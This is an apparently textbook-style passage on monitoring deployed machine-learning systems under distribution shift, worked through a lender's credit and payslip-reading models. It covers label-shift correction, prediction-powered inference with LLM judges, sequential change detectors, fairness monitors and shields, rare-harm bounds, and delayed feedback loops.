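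The assumption behind this figure can't be tested with unlabelled data, because any new mix of familiar applicants is compatible with an unchanged relation between their details and their outcomes. In the recession, every weight would be 1, so the estimate wouldn't change. The method also fails for the payslip fault, because it treats people whose income the payslip reader has understated like earlier applicants who really earned that little. Leest and colleagues note that optimal transport, which looks for the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into another, can handle changes that don't affect outcomes, such as recording faults. But researchers have mostly studied these estimators under strong assumptions about where the change comes from, and a population can change in the same month that a data feed breaks.

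Even under true covariate shift, the estimate may depend on a handful of cases. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which *FOSSIL* (2025) gives as

N_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 applicants in the old data were gig workers, and gig workers now make up 30% of applications. Each of the five gets a weight of 60, and the effective sample size drops to about 54. One more mistake among those five people would raise the estimated error rate by 6 percentage points. If the old data had contained no gig workers, weighting could not estimate the error rate for them.

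According to *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), the lender can weight the old data so that a few well-chosen averages, such as mean income, match the new data, without needing the full ratio of the two distributions. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that such weights also give the right average for any linear combination of the matched quantities. The estimated error rate should therefore be about right if the model's errors roughly follow such a combination. The same paper shows that large weights can still make the estimate unstable, so it also penalises the average squared weight.

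### Confusion-matrix correction under label shift

Label shift is the opposite assumption. Defaults become more or less common, but defaulters as a group look the same as before, and so do people who repay. The simplified model should therefore still flag 60% of defaulters and 5% of everyone else. If q is the new default rate, the model flags 0.60q + 0.05(1 − q) of all applicants. If it flags 27% of applicants, q is 40%.

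Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed this calculation for any number of outcomes. Let C be the confusion matrix, which records how often each combination of prediction and outcome occurred in the old data, and let μ list how often the model makes each prediction now. Then

w = C⁻¹μ

gives the ratio of new to old frequency for each outcome. Here the ratio is 4 for default and 0.67 for repayment. With these weights the old errors come to 40 × 4 + 45 × 0.67 ≈ 190, an error rate of 19%.

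The same data give an error rate of 14.8% under covariate shift and 19% under label shift. The implied default rates are even further apart, at about 19% and 40%. Garg and colleagues use two overlapping bell curves to prove that a method that is right under one of these assumptions is wrong under the other.

Lipton and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from earlier work that the covariate shift assumption suits predicting effects from causes, and the label shift assumption suits predicting causes from effects, as in diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. A missed payment is hard to classify because it might help push someone into default, or it might be a symptom of money trouble that has already begun. A recession affects both incomes and repayment, and neither assumption holds exactly when a factor that affects both inputs and outcomes is unobserved.

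Label shift has consequences that the lender can check. If it holds, the old data should match the new inputs after reweighting by w. The match is automatic with a single yes-or-no feature, as in this example, but with income, debts and employment, a mismatch would reveal some other kind of shift. A good match doesn't prove label shift, since the repayment rate could also have changed without affecting the inputs.

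The correction also requires that every outcome that occurs now occurs in the old data, and that C has an inverse, which means that the model's predictions must distinguish between the outcomes. The model can be biased or badly calibrated, but if it barely distinguishes defaulters from others, small errors in the share flagged become large errors in the estimated default rate. In the example, q = (share flagged − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), so an error of 1 percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of 1.8 points in the default rate. If the model flagged 12% of defaulters and 10% of everyone else, the same error would become 50 points.

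Lipton and colleagues' error bound has the same feature. With n old cases, m new ones and k outcomes, the squared error in w is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where σ, the smallest singular value of C, is close to zero for a model that barely distinguishes the outcomes. Small samples can even produce impossible answers. If the model flagged only 3% of applicants in a quiet month, the formula would give a default rate of about −4%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero when they use them for retraining. The lender could get steadier estimates by pooling several months of applications, but they would be less up to date.

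### Confidence as a substitute for labels

Many models attach a probability to each answer. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If it is calibrated on the new data, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so its operator can estimate accuracy without labels.

Suppose the lender's full risk model was right about 90% of old cases with an average confidence of 94%, and its average confidence this month is 88%. Garg and colleagues compare several ways to use such figures, including these:

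- Average confidence takes the 88% at face value.
- Difference of confidences subtracts the 6-point drop in confidence from the old accuracy, which gives 84%. The model can be overconfident as long as it is overconfident by the same amount as before.
- Average thresholded confidence, their own method, finds the confidence level t below which 10% of the old cases fell, because 10% was the old error rate. If t is 0.70 and 18% of this month's cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

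On the old data, there are as many right answers below the threshold t as wrong answers above it. The estimate is correct if these two numbers are also equal on the new data, even if the threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Garg and colleagues prove that they are equal in a simple setting where each case has one genuine clue and one unreliable clue, and only the reliability of the second changes. If the genuine clue starts to vary over a narrower range, the method can overestimate accuracy.

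All of these methods fail in the recession. The same applicants get the same confidence scores, so the last two estimates stay at 90% however many people default. Assuming that a model is calibrated on new data means assuming something about the missing outcomes. Garg and colleagues point out that deep learning models calibrated on old data are seldom calibrated on new data.

### Two-sample tests and harmless shifts

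A lender that trusts none of these assumptions can still ask whether its data have changed. A two-sample test measures the difference between an old sample and a new one, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

D = max |F₀(x) − Fₜ(x)|,

where F₀(x) might be the share of old applicants with an income of x or less, and Fₜ(x) the share of new ones. With 10,000 applications in each sample, a gap of about 1.9 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With 330 in each, it takes about 10.6 points.

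Such tests are weak when the inputs have many features, so Lipton and colleagues test the model's predictions instead. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of outcomes does. If label shift doesn't hold, a change in the predictions still means that the inputs have changed, but unchanged predictions are weak evidence that the inputs are the same, because the model might flag 10.5% of a very different population. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several tests and also favoured condensing the inputs with a trained classifier first.

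A statistically significant shift may do little harm. The credit model errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed share rises from 10% to 11% between two months of 10,000 applications each, the p-value is about 0.02, but the error rate rises only from 6.5% to 6.65%. A lender with ten times as many applications would get a much smaller p-value for the same small increase in the error rate. The recession lowers accuracy by 30 points but produces no significant result.

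A significant result is therefore a reason to investigate but a poor trigger for automatic retraining. Rabanser and colleagues found that a classifier trained to tell new data from old helped them judge whether a shift was harmful. The classifier can also pick out the cases most typical of the shift for staff to examine. Repeating a test every day or month produces more false alarms, and controlling them requires separate methods.

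### Combining a small audit with an automatic judge

A few labels can reveal a change that unlimited unlabelled data can't. If the lender somehow learned the outcomes of 100 random applicants with the recession profile and 60 had repaid, the 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate would run from about 50% to 70%, well below the old 90%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the inputs stay the same but random noise corrupts the outcomes. The model is then equally unreliable everywhere, so an audit only has to estimate one number.

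Staff can audit the document reader immediately by rereading payslips. Checking 10,000 applications a month would take too long, but a language model could act as an automatic judge and accept or reject each output. Since the judge makes mistakes too, its acceptance rate may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small audited sample to estimate the bias and remove it:

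θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ].

The first sum covers all N outputs and the second covers the n audited ones. The judge's verdict f and the human verdict Y are each 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

Suppose the judge accepts 96% of the month's 10,000 outputs. Staff audit 500 chosen at random, of which the judge accepts 95% and people accept 90%. The judge is 5 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 96% − 5% = 91%. Its 95% confidence interval is

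θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_f is the variance of the judge's verdicts and σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the difference between judge and people. The acceptance rates alone don't determine the interval, because it depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about the same output. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size for a yes-or-no judge and gives its exact variance. In this example, σ²_{f−Y} is the share of disagreements minus 0.05². The table compares two judges that would produce the same acceptance rates.

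| Method | Disagreements in 500 audited outputs | Estimate with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People only | – | 90% ± 2.6 |
| Judge that accepts 25 of the 50 bad outputs and every good one | 25 | 91% ± 1.9 |
| Judge that accepts all 50 bad outputs and rejects 25 good ones | 75 | 91% ± 3.4 |

If the standard requires 95% of outputs to be correct, the judge's raw figure of 96%, with a sampling error of 0.4 points, would wrongly indicate that the reader met it. Both corrected intervals lie entirely below 95%. Compared with the audit alone, the better judge makes the estimate more precise and the worse one makes it less precise.

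Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this last problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ. For an average such as this one, the estimate becomes

θ̂_λ = (1/n) Σ Yⱼ + λ[(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ f(Xⱼ)].

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The best value of λ is Cov(Y, f)/[(1 + n/N) Var(f)], which is about 1.1 for the better judge. For the worse judge it is slightly negative, so the lender could set λ to zero and use the human figure of 90%. In large samples the adjusted method is never less precise than the audit alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) argues that using predictions only where they are informative can be better than using all of them. For example, the lender might use the judge for printed payslips but not for handwritten ones.

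The guarantee for large samples doesn't hold for tiny audits. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference sometimes does worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce. Its software requires at least 15 labelled items to report any result, and an audit that small would still leave a wide interval.

The basic method also assumes that the audited outputs are a random sample of the outputs being assessed, and that nobody has tuned the judge on the audited outputs. If a payroll firm changes its payslips between February and March, a February audit can't safely correct the judge in March, because the judge may overlook the missing overtime just as the reader did. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction that stays unbiased when the audited and live data differ, given an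 assumption about the judge. For instance, if the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same, the lender can reuse the label-shift calculation. The better judge accepts every good output and half of the bad ones, so an acceptance rate of 96% would mean that 92% of outputs are good. But a new payslip layout could easily change those error rates, so the lender would need a fresh audit.

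For the risk model, missed instalments in the first three months could serve as the judge, and last year's loans as the audited sample. But those loans predate the recession, so the correction will be wrong if the recession changes how often borrowers who miss early instalments go on to default.

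## Theory: alarms for accuracy, fairness and safety

From one audit of 500 payslips, the lender can estimate how accurate its document reader is this month. A monitor repeats such a check for as long as the system runs, and every repetition is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still raises an alarm on 5% of days. Over 30 independent days, the probability of at least one false alarm is

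1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Repeated testing can still raise too many false alarms when each test uses all the data collected so far instead of only today's. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams whose average never changed and recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as the data came in. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. But the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose above 10%.

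The lender could divide a total false-alarm allowance of 5% among the tests. In one scheme Podkopaev and Ramdas examined, the i-th test gets a share proportional to 1/i², which leaves about 3% for the first day and 0.003% for the thirtieth. This controls false alarms, but later tests require very strong evidence because the scheme doesn't account for the data that consecutive tests share.

### Cumulative sums and drift detectors

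The statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, the cumulative-sum chart. Suppose staff at the lender reread 100 payslips a week and the reader normally misreads 5 of them. The chart adds up each week's excess over a reference value k, and never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

where xₜ is the number of misread payslips in week t. It raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a limit h. The reference value usually lies about halfway between the normal count and the count worth catching. If the lender wants to catch a rise from 5 to 10, k = 7 is reasonable, and here h is 8.

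| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread payslips | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The alarm comes in week 8, three weeks after the reader got worse. A chart that judged each week separately, with the common limit of three standard deviations above normal, would have needed at least 12 misread payslips in one week to raise an alarm, so it would have missed the change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same framework to language models, where the change may come from users' prompts, the model itself, its search tools or the policy on refusals.

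Two well-known drift detectors work on a stream of right and wrong predictions. DDM (drift detection method, 2004) tracks the error rate p and its standard error s, and stores their values from when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two of the stored standard errors, and declares drift at three. ADWIN (adaptive windowing, 2007) keeps a window of recent results, which grows while nothing changes. When the averages of an older and a newer part of the window differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN shrinks the window by dropping the older part.

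*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that early detectors of this kind need labels, which operators usually don't have when they need the alarm. These detectors would suit the lender's document reader, but for the default-risk model, DDM would be tracking errors on loans made a year ago.

### Evidence that stays valid at every look

A newer family of tests measures evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets that the reader misreads 10% of payslips, not 5%. Each audited payslip multiplies the gambler's money by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.10/0.05 = 2 for a misread payslip and 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947 for a correct one. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

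0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1,

so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits the probability of ever multiplying one's money by c in a fair game to 1/c. If the lender raises the alarm at £20, the probability that it will ever raise a false one is at most 5%, whether it looks after every payslip or once a year. If the true rate is 10%, the gambler typically needs about 145 payslips to reach £20.

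That guarantee covers unlimited time, but a single bet is slow to detect a fault that starts late. With the weekly figures above, a gambler who began in week 1 would have only half a penny left by the end of week 4 and about £5 by week 8. A gambler who began in week 5 would have about £30 after two weeks. Nobody knows in advance when a fault will begin, so the lender could stake a new £1 every week and raise the alarm when any of the bets reaches £20. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain, using a 1971 result by Gary Lorden, how this weakens the guarantee. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited to 5%, and the lender is guaranteed only an average of at least 20 weeks before the first one. For an average of at least 200 weeks, it would need a threshold of £200, which the week-5 bet passes in week 8. Page's chart works in much the same way, because its sum restarts whenever it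 hits zero.

The same reasoning produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. To build one for the error rate, the lender sets up a separate bet against each possible rate and keeps the rates for which the gambler has not yet turned £1 into £20. Each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval at the same moment, but the 95% guarantee holds however often the lender checks.

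Conformal martingales extend the bet to cases where nobody can name an alternative error rate. Each new case gets a score for strangeness, such as the distance between prediction and outcome, and a p-value, which is roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as large. If the order of the cases carries no information, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no strategy makes money on average. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the gambler's money by

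1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1.

If the new case is stranger than 97 of 99 earlier ones, p is about 0.025, and a bet on strange cases (ε = −1) multiplies the money by about 1.5. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test raises an alarm for any change in the data, even a harmless one.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Podkopaev and Ramdas let the user choose a loss function, a tolerance ε_tol for how far the risk may rise, and a maximum probability δ of ever raising a false alarm. Their monitor then compares two bounds. The first is an upper bound U on the risk at release, which has a probability of at most δ_S of being too low. The second is a confidence sequence of lower bounds Lₜ on the live risk, with a probability of at most δ_T that any of them is ever too high. The monitor raises an alarm when

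Lₜ > U + ε_tol.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most δ_S + δ_T = δ. This holds for any type of shift, as long as the cases are independent and the loss has a known maximum.

Suppose the reader misread 50 of 1,000 payslips at release, so that U is about 6.5%, and the lender tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. The alarm then sounds only when the lower bound on the live error rate passes 11.5%. If the true rate rises from 5% to 11%, the increase exceeds the tolerance, but the monitor will probably never detect it, however many payslips staff reread. A larger test at release would typically bring U closer to the true error rate at release, so the monitor could detect smaller increases.

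If the live data keep changing, the guarantee applies to the running risk, the average risk since deployment. This average can hide a late fault. Suppose the reader has an error rate of 5% for ten months, then jumps to 20%. Even if every error is known, the running average takes another five months to reach 10%. Restarting the test at regular intervals shortens the wait but gives only the weaker guarantee described above. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests the current risk instead of the average. In either case, larger faults are easier to catch. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a method whose expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger.

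Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their monitor on image classifiers. With handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only one of the distortions they tested, moving the digit within the frame, was consistently harmful. With small colour photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm. Moving the digit looks like the mildest distortion to a human eye, so a person who guessed from the images which shifts mattered would have got the digits wrong. Measuring the loss directly was therefore useful, but it requires labels.

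### Harmful shifts with few labels or none

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2024) adapted the test for predictions whose outcomes arrive late, such as credit scores. They train a second model to predict the size of the original model's errors. Its estimates are usually poor, so they use it only to flag cases where the error is probably large.

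Suppose it flags 10% of cases at release, and labels show that 8% of all cases are correctly flagged and 2% wrongly flagged. Later it flags 16%. The test assumes that wrongly flagged cases still make up no more than 2% of all cases, so at least 14% must have large errors, compared with the 8% correctly flagged at release. If the difference is larger than the statistical uncertainty, the test raises an alarm.

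The false-alarm guarantee depends on that assumption, which nobody can check without labels. An influx of unusual applicants whom the risk model predicts well would violate the assumption and could set off a false alarm. In the recession, the test raises no alarm when it should, because the second model flags the same share as before.

In experiments with artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. These results are not strictly comparable, because Amoukou and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if the same version of the test, given the true errors, would have raised an alarm. In a harder trial with US census data, they trained a model to predict high incomes in each state in 2014, then applied it to other states and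 later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the simpler version. It detected these shifts on average about 430 cases after they began, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

A monitor that gets a few true labels doesn't need this assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with prediction-powered inference, the method that corrects an automatic judge with a small audit. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 cases labelled by another model. In an image experiment, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a labels-only version at about step 800, while a monitor without true labels raised none. For a language model answering exam-style questions, the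 risk passed the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively.

The automatic labels cut the delay by 20% in the first case and 12% in the second. These modest reductions are worth having if the labels cost almost nothing. The alarm came sooner with a better judge. In the language-model task, it came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at about step 509 with the weakest model. Zhang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of 25% by default, which would be high for a system that retrains itself after every alarm.

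### Alarms that help to choose a remedy

WATCH, the monitor by Prinster and colleagues, distinguishes between types of shift by running two conformal martingales side by side. The first uses only the inputs. The second uses inputs and outcomes, and when the inputs begin to shift, it reweights the old data to match the new mix. If only the first raises an alarm, the shift is mild and reweighting has dealt with it. If both do, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. If only the second does, WATCH diagnoses concept drift.

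On three tabular datasets with simulated concept drift, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's older test. Both had a false-alarm probability of 1%, and Prinster and colleagues set the older test's tolerance to zero. But WATCH tests for any change that reweighting can't explain, so it could raise an alarm because the model's errors had become unusually small. A lender that wants to ignore changes below a stated tolerance still needs the older test.

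WATCH also requires outcomes, and it can diagnose only changes in the population. The payslip fault changes both the recorded incomes and their relation to repayment, so both monitors could react, and WATCH would then wrongly report an extreme covariate shift.

The paper's history is a reason for some caution about guarantees of this kind. The main theorem in its first four versions lacked a necessary condition: the next case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. They say the experiments and practical claims are unaffected, because the condition holds automatically in the setting they tested.

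Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates two kinds of change in a model that predicts which mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so early repayments rise across the board. The model's ranking of borrowers may still be as good as before. Write θ for a loan's predicted log-odds of early repayment. Xu assumes that its true log-odds are α + βθ, where α is the general level and β measures how strongly the scores are related to the outcome. Suppose that exactly one of two loans repays early this month. The probability that it is the first loan is

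e^(βθ₁) / (e^(βθ₁) + e^(βθ₂)).

Because the level α has cancelled out, Xu can monitor β by looking only at which loans were repaid early, given how many were, even while interest rates move α up and down. An alarm about α requires a simple adjustment to the level of the predictions, while an alarm about β requires a review of the model.

Xu tested this on loans from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, from January 2016 to August 2025. The level alarm went off in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The test for whether β had fallen below a preset limit never went off. A more sensitive rule for any change in β detected a fall for the frozen model in April 2018, but the fall was not large enough to breach the limit.

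The study also shows how little an ordinary dashboard can reveal. Banks often track AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen loan that was repaid early than to one that wasn't. In simulations with β held constant, Xu reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC between 2004 and 2015. Most of the movement in AUC would therefore have happened even if the relation between the model's scores and the outcome had stayed the same.

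### Fairness as a running count

Let n_a and n_b be the numbers of applicants from two groups so far, and let m_a and m_b be the numbers approved. Demographic parity compares approval rates:

gap = |m_a/n_a − m_b/n_b|.

Equal opportunity uses the same formula but counts only people who would repay. The lender can update the first measure after every decision, but equal opportunity depends on repayment records, which are late and incomplete.

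*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) proposed monitors that observe a system's decisions one at a time and update an estimate of its fairness after each. The monitor in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) checks the decisions the system actually makes and reports statistical error bounds with its estimate. Earlier methods mostly verified a system in advance, across all the sequences of decisions it might produce. A runtime monitor needs no access to the model's internal workings, so an outside auditor could operate one. But its error bounds depend on modelling events as a Markov chain, a simplification in which the next event depends only on the current state. If, for example, a lender's applicants or rules change in ways the chain leaves out, the bounds may be wrong.

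Error bounds matter because fairness measures are noisy. If the lender approves 60% of 9,000 applicants from one group and 57% of 1,000 from another in a month, the 95% interval for the gap is 3 ± 3.2 percentage points. The month's data are therefore consistent with no gap and with a gap of 6 points.

Errors within a small group are even harder to track. Suppose a group's error rate rises from 10% to 15%. With 50 labelled cases, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/50) ≈ 4.2 points, so the rise is only about 1.2 standard errors, which often happens by chance. With 5,000 cases, it is about 12 standard errors. A group that makes up a tenth of the lender's applicants supplies 5,000 cases in five months, but one that makes up a hundredth takes more than four years. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely, just as repeated testing does. If 20 independent groups are each tested at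 the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### Fairness shields

A fairness shield monitors a model's decisions and can override them. In *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024), the shield receives each applicant's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for changing that recommendation. It then makes the final decision so that the gap between groups is within a limit κ at the end of a fixed period, with the smallest possible total penalty.

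Suppose the two groups' approval rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points after 20 applicants. With one applicant left, the lender has approved 6 of 10 people from the first group and 4 of 9 from the second. The last applicant belongs to the second group, and the model recommends refusal. A refusal would leave approval rates of 60% and 40%, so the shield approves the loan, which makes the rates 60% and 50%. If only 3 of the 9 had been approved, neither decision would have met the limit, so the shield has to plan ahead.

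Cano and colleagues compute the shield's plan backwards from the end of the period. A final count within the limit has a penalty of 0, and any other has an infinite penalty. Changing a recommendation also adds a penalty. At each earlier step, the shield follows or changes the recommendation, whichever has the lower expected total penalty. For demographic parity, it only has to track four numbers (applicants and approvals in each group), which keeps the computation manageable.

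The shield is guaranteed to meet the fairness limit for every possible sequence of applicants, whereas most earlier methods are fair only on average over many sequences. If the shield has wrong information about future applicants, it may make more changes than necessary, but it still meets the limit. Repeating the guarantee every month or quarter requires the extra assumption that neither group is too rare within a period.

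However, the guarantee applies to a count, not to individuals, and the last applicant in the example got a loan partly because of their place in the queue. The same person might have been refused a day earlier. In their experiments, Cano and colleagues gave every change the same penalty, which limits how many decisions the shield alters but doesn't influence which applicants are affected. Penalties that reflect the model's confidence would shift the changes towards borderline applicants. A shield for equal opportunity also needs the true outcome after each decision, which the lender doesn't have.

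### Fair components in an unfair system

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that classifiers that are fair in isolation can form an unfair system. Suppose the lender requires applicants to pass a fraud check and a credit check, and each check passes 80% of both groups. In the first group, the same people pass both checks, so 80% get through. In the second, the results are independent, so 64% get through. A monitor on either check would find no gap between the groups, although their overall pass rates differ by 16 percentage points.

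Dwork and Ilvento also show that unfair components can combine into a fair system. If the first check passes 90% of one group and 80% of the other, and the second passes 80% and 90% of those who remain, 72% of each group gets through. A monitor on the final decision would report no problem. But if an automatic system repaired only the first check, so that it passed 90% of both groups, the final rates would become 72% and 81%. The lender needs to monitor both the components and the final decision, and to test any repair on the whole pipeline.

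### Safety and events that have not happened

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, and its safety standard allows the chatbot to reveal another customer's data in at most one conversation per million. No leak has occurred in the first n conversations. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

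(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the standard. The lender would need three million clean conversations to show that it met the standard. At 100,000 a month, that would take two and a half years, and engineers will probably change the chatbot in that time.

The bound is also optimistic. If reviewers notice only half of all leaks, the bound doubles to 6/n. It assumes that conversations are independent, which they aren't if many users ask nearly the same question or someone reuses a prompt that works. A deterioration is as hard to detect as a violation. If the leak rate doubled from one to two per million, the expected number of leaks would rise from 1.2 to 2.4 a year, but even at the old rate, the probability of two or more leaks in a year is about a third.

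Monitoring rare harms therefore requires proxies, which are more frequent events related to the harm. The lender could count near misses, such as conversations in which the chatbot retrieves another customer's record but a filter blocks the reply. If these normally happen 100 times a month, the lender would notice a doubling within about a week.

Near misses, like missed instalments as an early sign of default, are informative only while their relation to the harm stays the same. If the filter breaks, blocked replies become rarer and leaks become more common, so the proxy improves as safety gets worse. A new kind of leak, perhaps through a summary of several customers' complaints, might produce no near misses. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) similarly notes that monitoring in general detects a shift quickly when the metric chosen in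 advance matches it, but that a badly matched metric may have little or no power to detect it.

Another proxy is a score from a second model. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a 2025 method that scores a language model's work after each step and bets that the final answer will be wrong. Each score raises or lowers the gambler's money according to how much more typical it is of failed attempts than of successful ones. Stopping the model when the money reaches £20 interrupts at most 5% of successful attempts. Developers need examples of both successes and failures to calculate the odds. They can collect thousands of wrong answers, but a lender that has never had a leak has no real leaks to learn from. Leaks are also so rare that even a detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in a thousand would give staff about a thousand false reports to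 check for every real leak.

### Who sets the standard

Podkopaev and Ramdas leave the most important settings to the user: the loss, the tolerance and the false-alarm probability. Each choice affects who is harmed by mistakes. If the lender tolerates 5 more errors per 100 payslips, its monitor will by design not raise an alarm over 500 extra misread payslips a month. A lower false-alarm probability saves engineers' time but leaves applicants exposed to real faults for longer.

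In practice, the choice may fall to legislators, regulators, a firm's managers or whichever engineer configures the software. Cano and colleagues note that regulators usually assess fairness at fixed intervals, such as yearly or quarterly, so their shields are designed to meet the fairness requirement by the end of each interval. A lender could satisfy such a rule at the end of each quarter and break it in between. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) connects runtime monitoring with the human oversight that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires. Someone still has to choose the fairness measure, but the tool's specification language lets users state it concisely and explicitly.

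Standards can also conflict. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay a loan, and the lender's model approves exactly those people. The model satisfies equal opportunity, since everyone who would repay gets a loan, but the two groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. The lender could equalise the rates by refusing a quarter of the reliable applicants in the first group, but approval rates among reliable applicants would then differ by 25 points, which violates equal opportunity. Or it could approve half of the people in the second group who would default. This would satisfy both fairness measures, but the lender would lose money and some borrowers would take on debts they can't repay.

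Safety conflicts with usefulness in the same way, because a chatbot that refuses every question will never leak anything but is also useless. If the lender gives a policy engine several standards without ranking them, the engine may meet one by violating another. Data can't determine the ranking, so people have to set it before the system starts to adjust itself.

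## Theory: when automatic correction settles and when it makes things worse

After an alarm, a self-adjusting system makes a change, measures the result and uses that measurement to choose the next change. This is a feedback loop. Whether errors shrink or grow depends largely on the size of each correction and the age of the measurement it is based on.

Suppose the lender's default-risk model has started to predict default rates that are 4 percentage points too low. Every month, software compares the defaults among year-old loans with the original predictions for those loans, and shifts all new predictions by a fraction k of the error. Write e(t) for the error in the predictions of month t, and d for the delay in months. Then

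e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d).

Without a delay, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − k. If k is 0.5, the error halves every month. If k is 1.5, an error of 4 points becomes −2 and then 1, so each correction overshoots but the error still settles toward zero. If k is above 2, every overshoot is larger than the error before it.

Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, published the condition for any delay in a journal of population biology. The error dies away exactly when

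0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one month and about 0.126 with the lender's delay of 12 months. At the limit, the error swings back and forth forever. For example, with a one-month delay and k = 1, an error of 4 points becomes 0, −4, −4, 0, 4, 4, repeating every six months. A proof in Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* (1999) implies that a full cycle at the limit takes 4d + 2 periods, or 50 months for the lender.

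The table follows the lender's error from 4 points under three settings.

| Share of measured error removed each month | Error after 13 months | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.7 points | Never overshoots, but takes 21 months to halve |
| 10% | −1.2 points | Reaches −3.0 in month 22 and 2.1 in month 49, then slowly settles |
| 25% | −9.0 points | Reaches −10.5 in month 16, then swings more and more widely |

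With the 25% setting, the error is already zero in month 4. But the loans that come due over the next nine months all date from before the first correction and still show an error of 4 points, so the software keeps shifting the predictions by a point a month.

### Slower loops, dead bands and prediction

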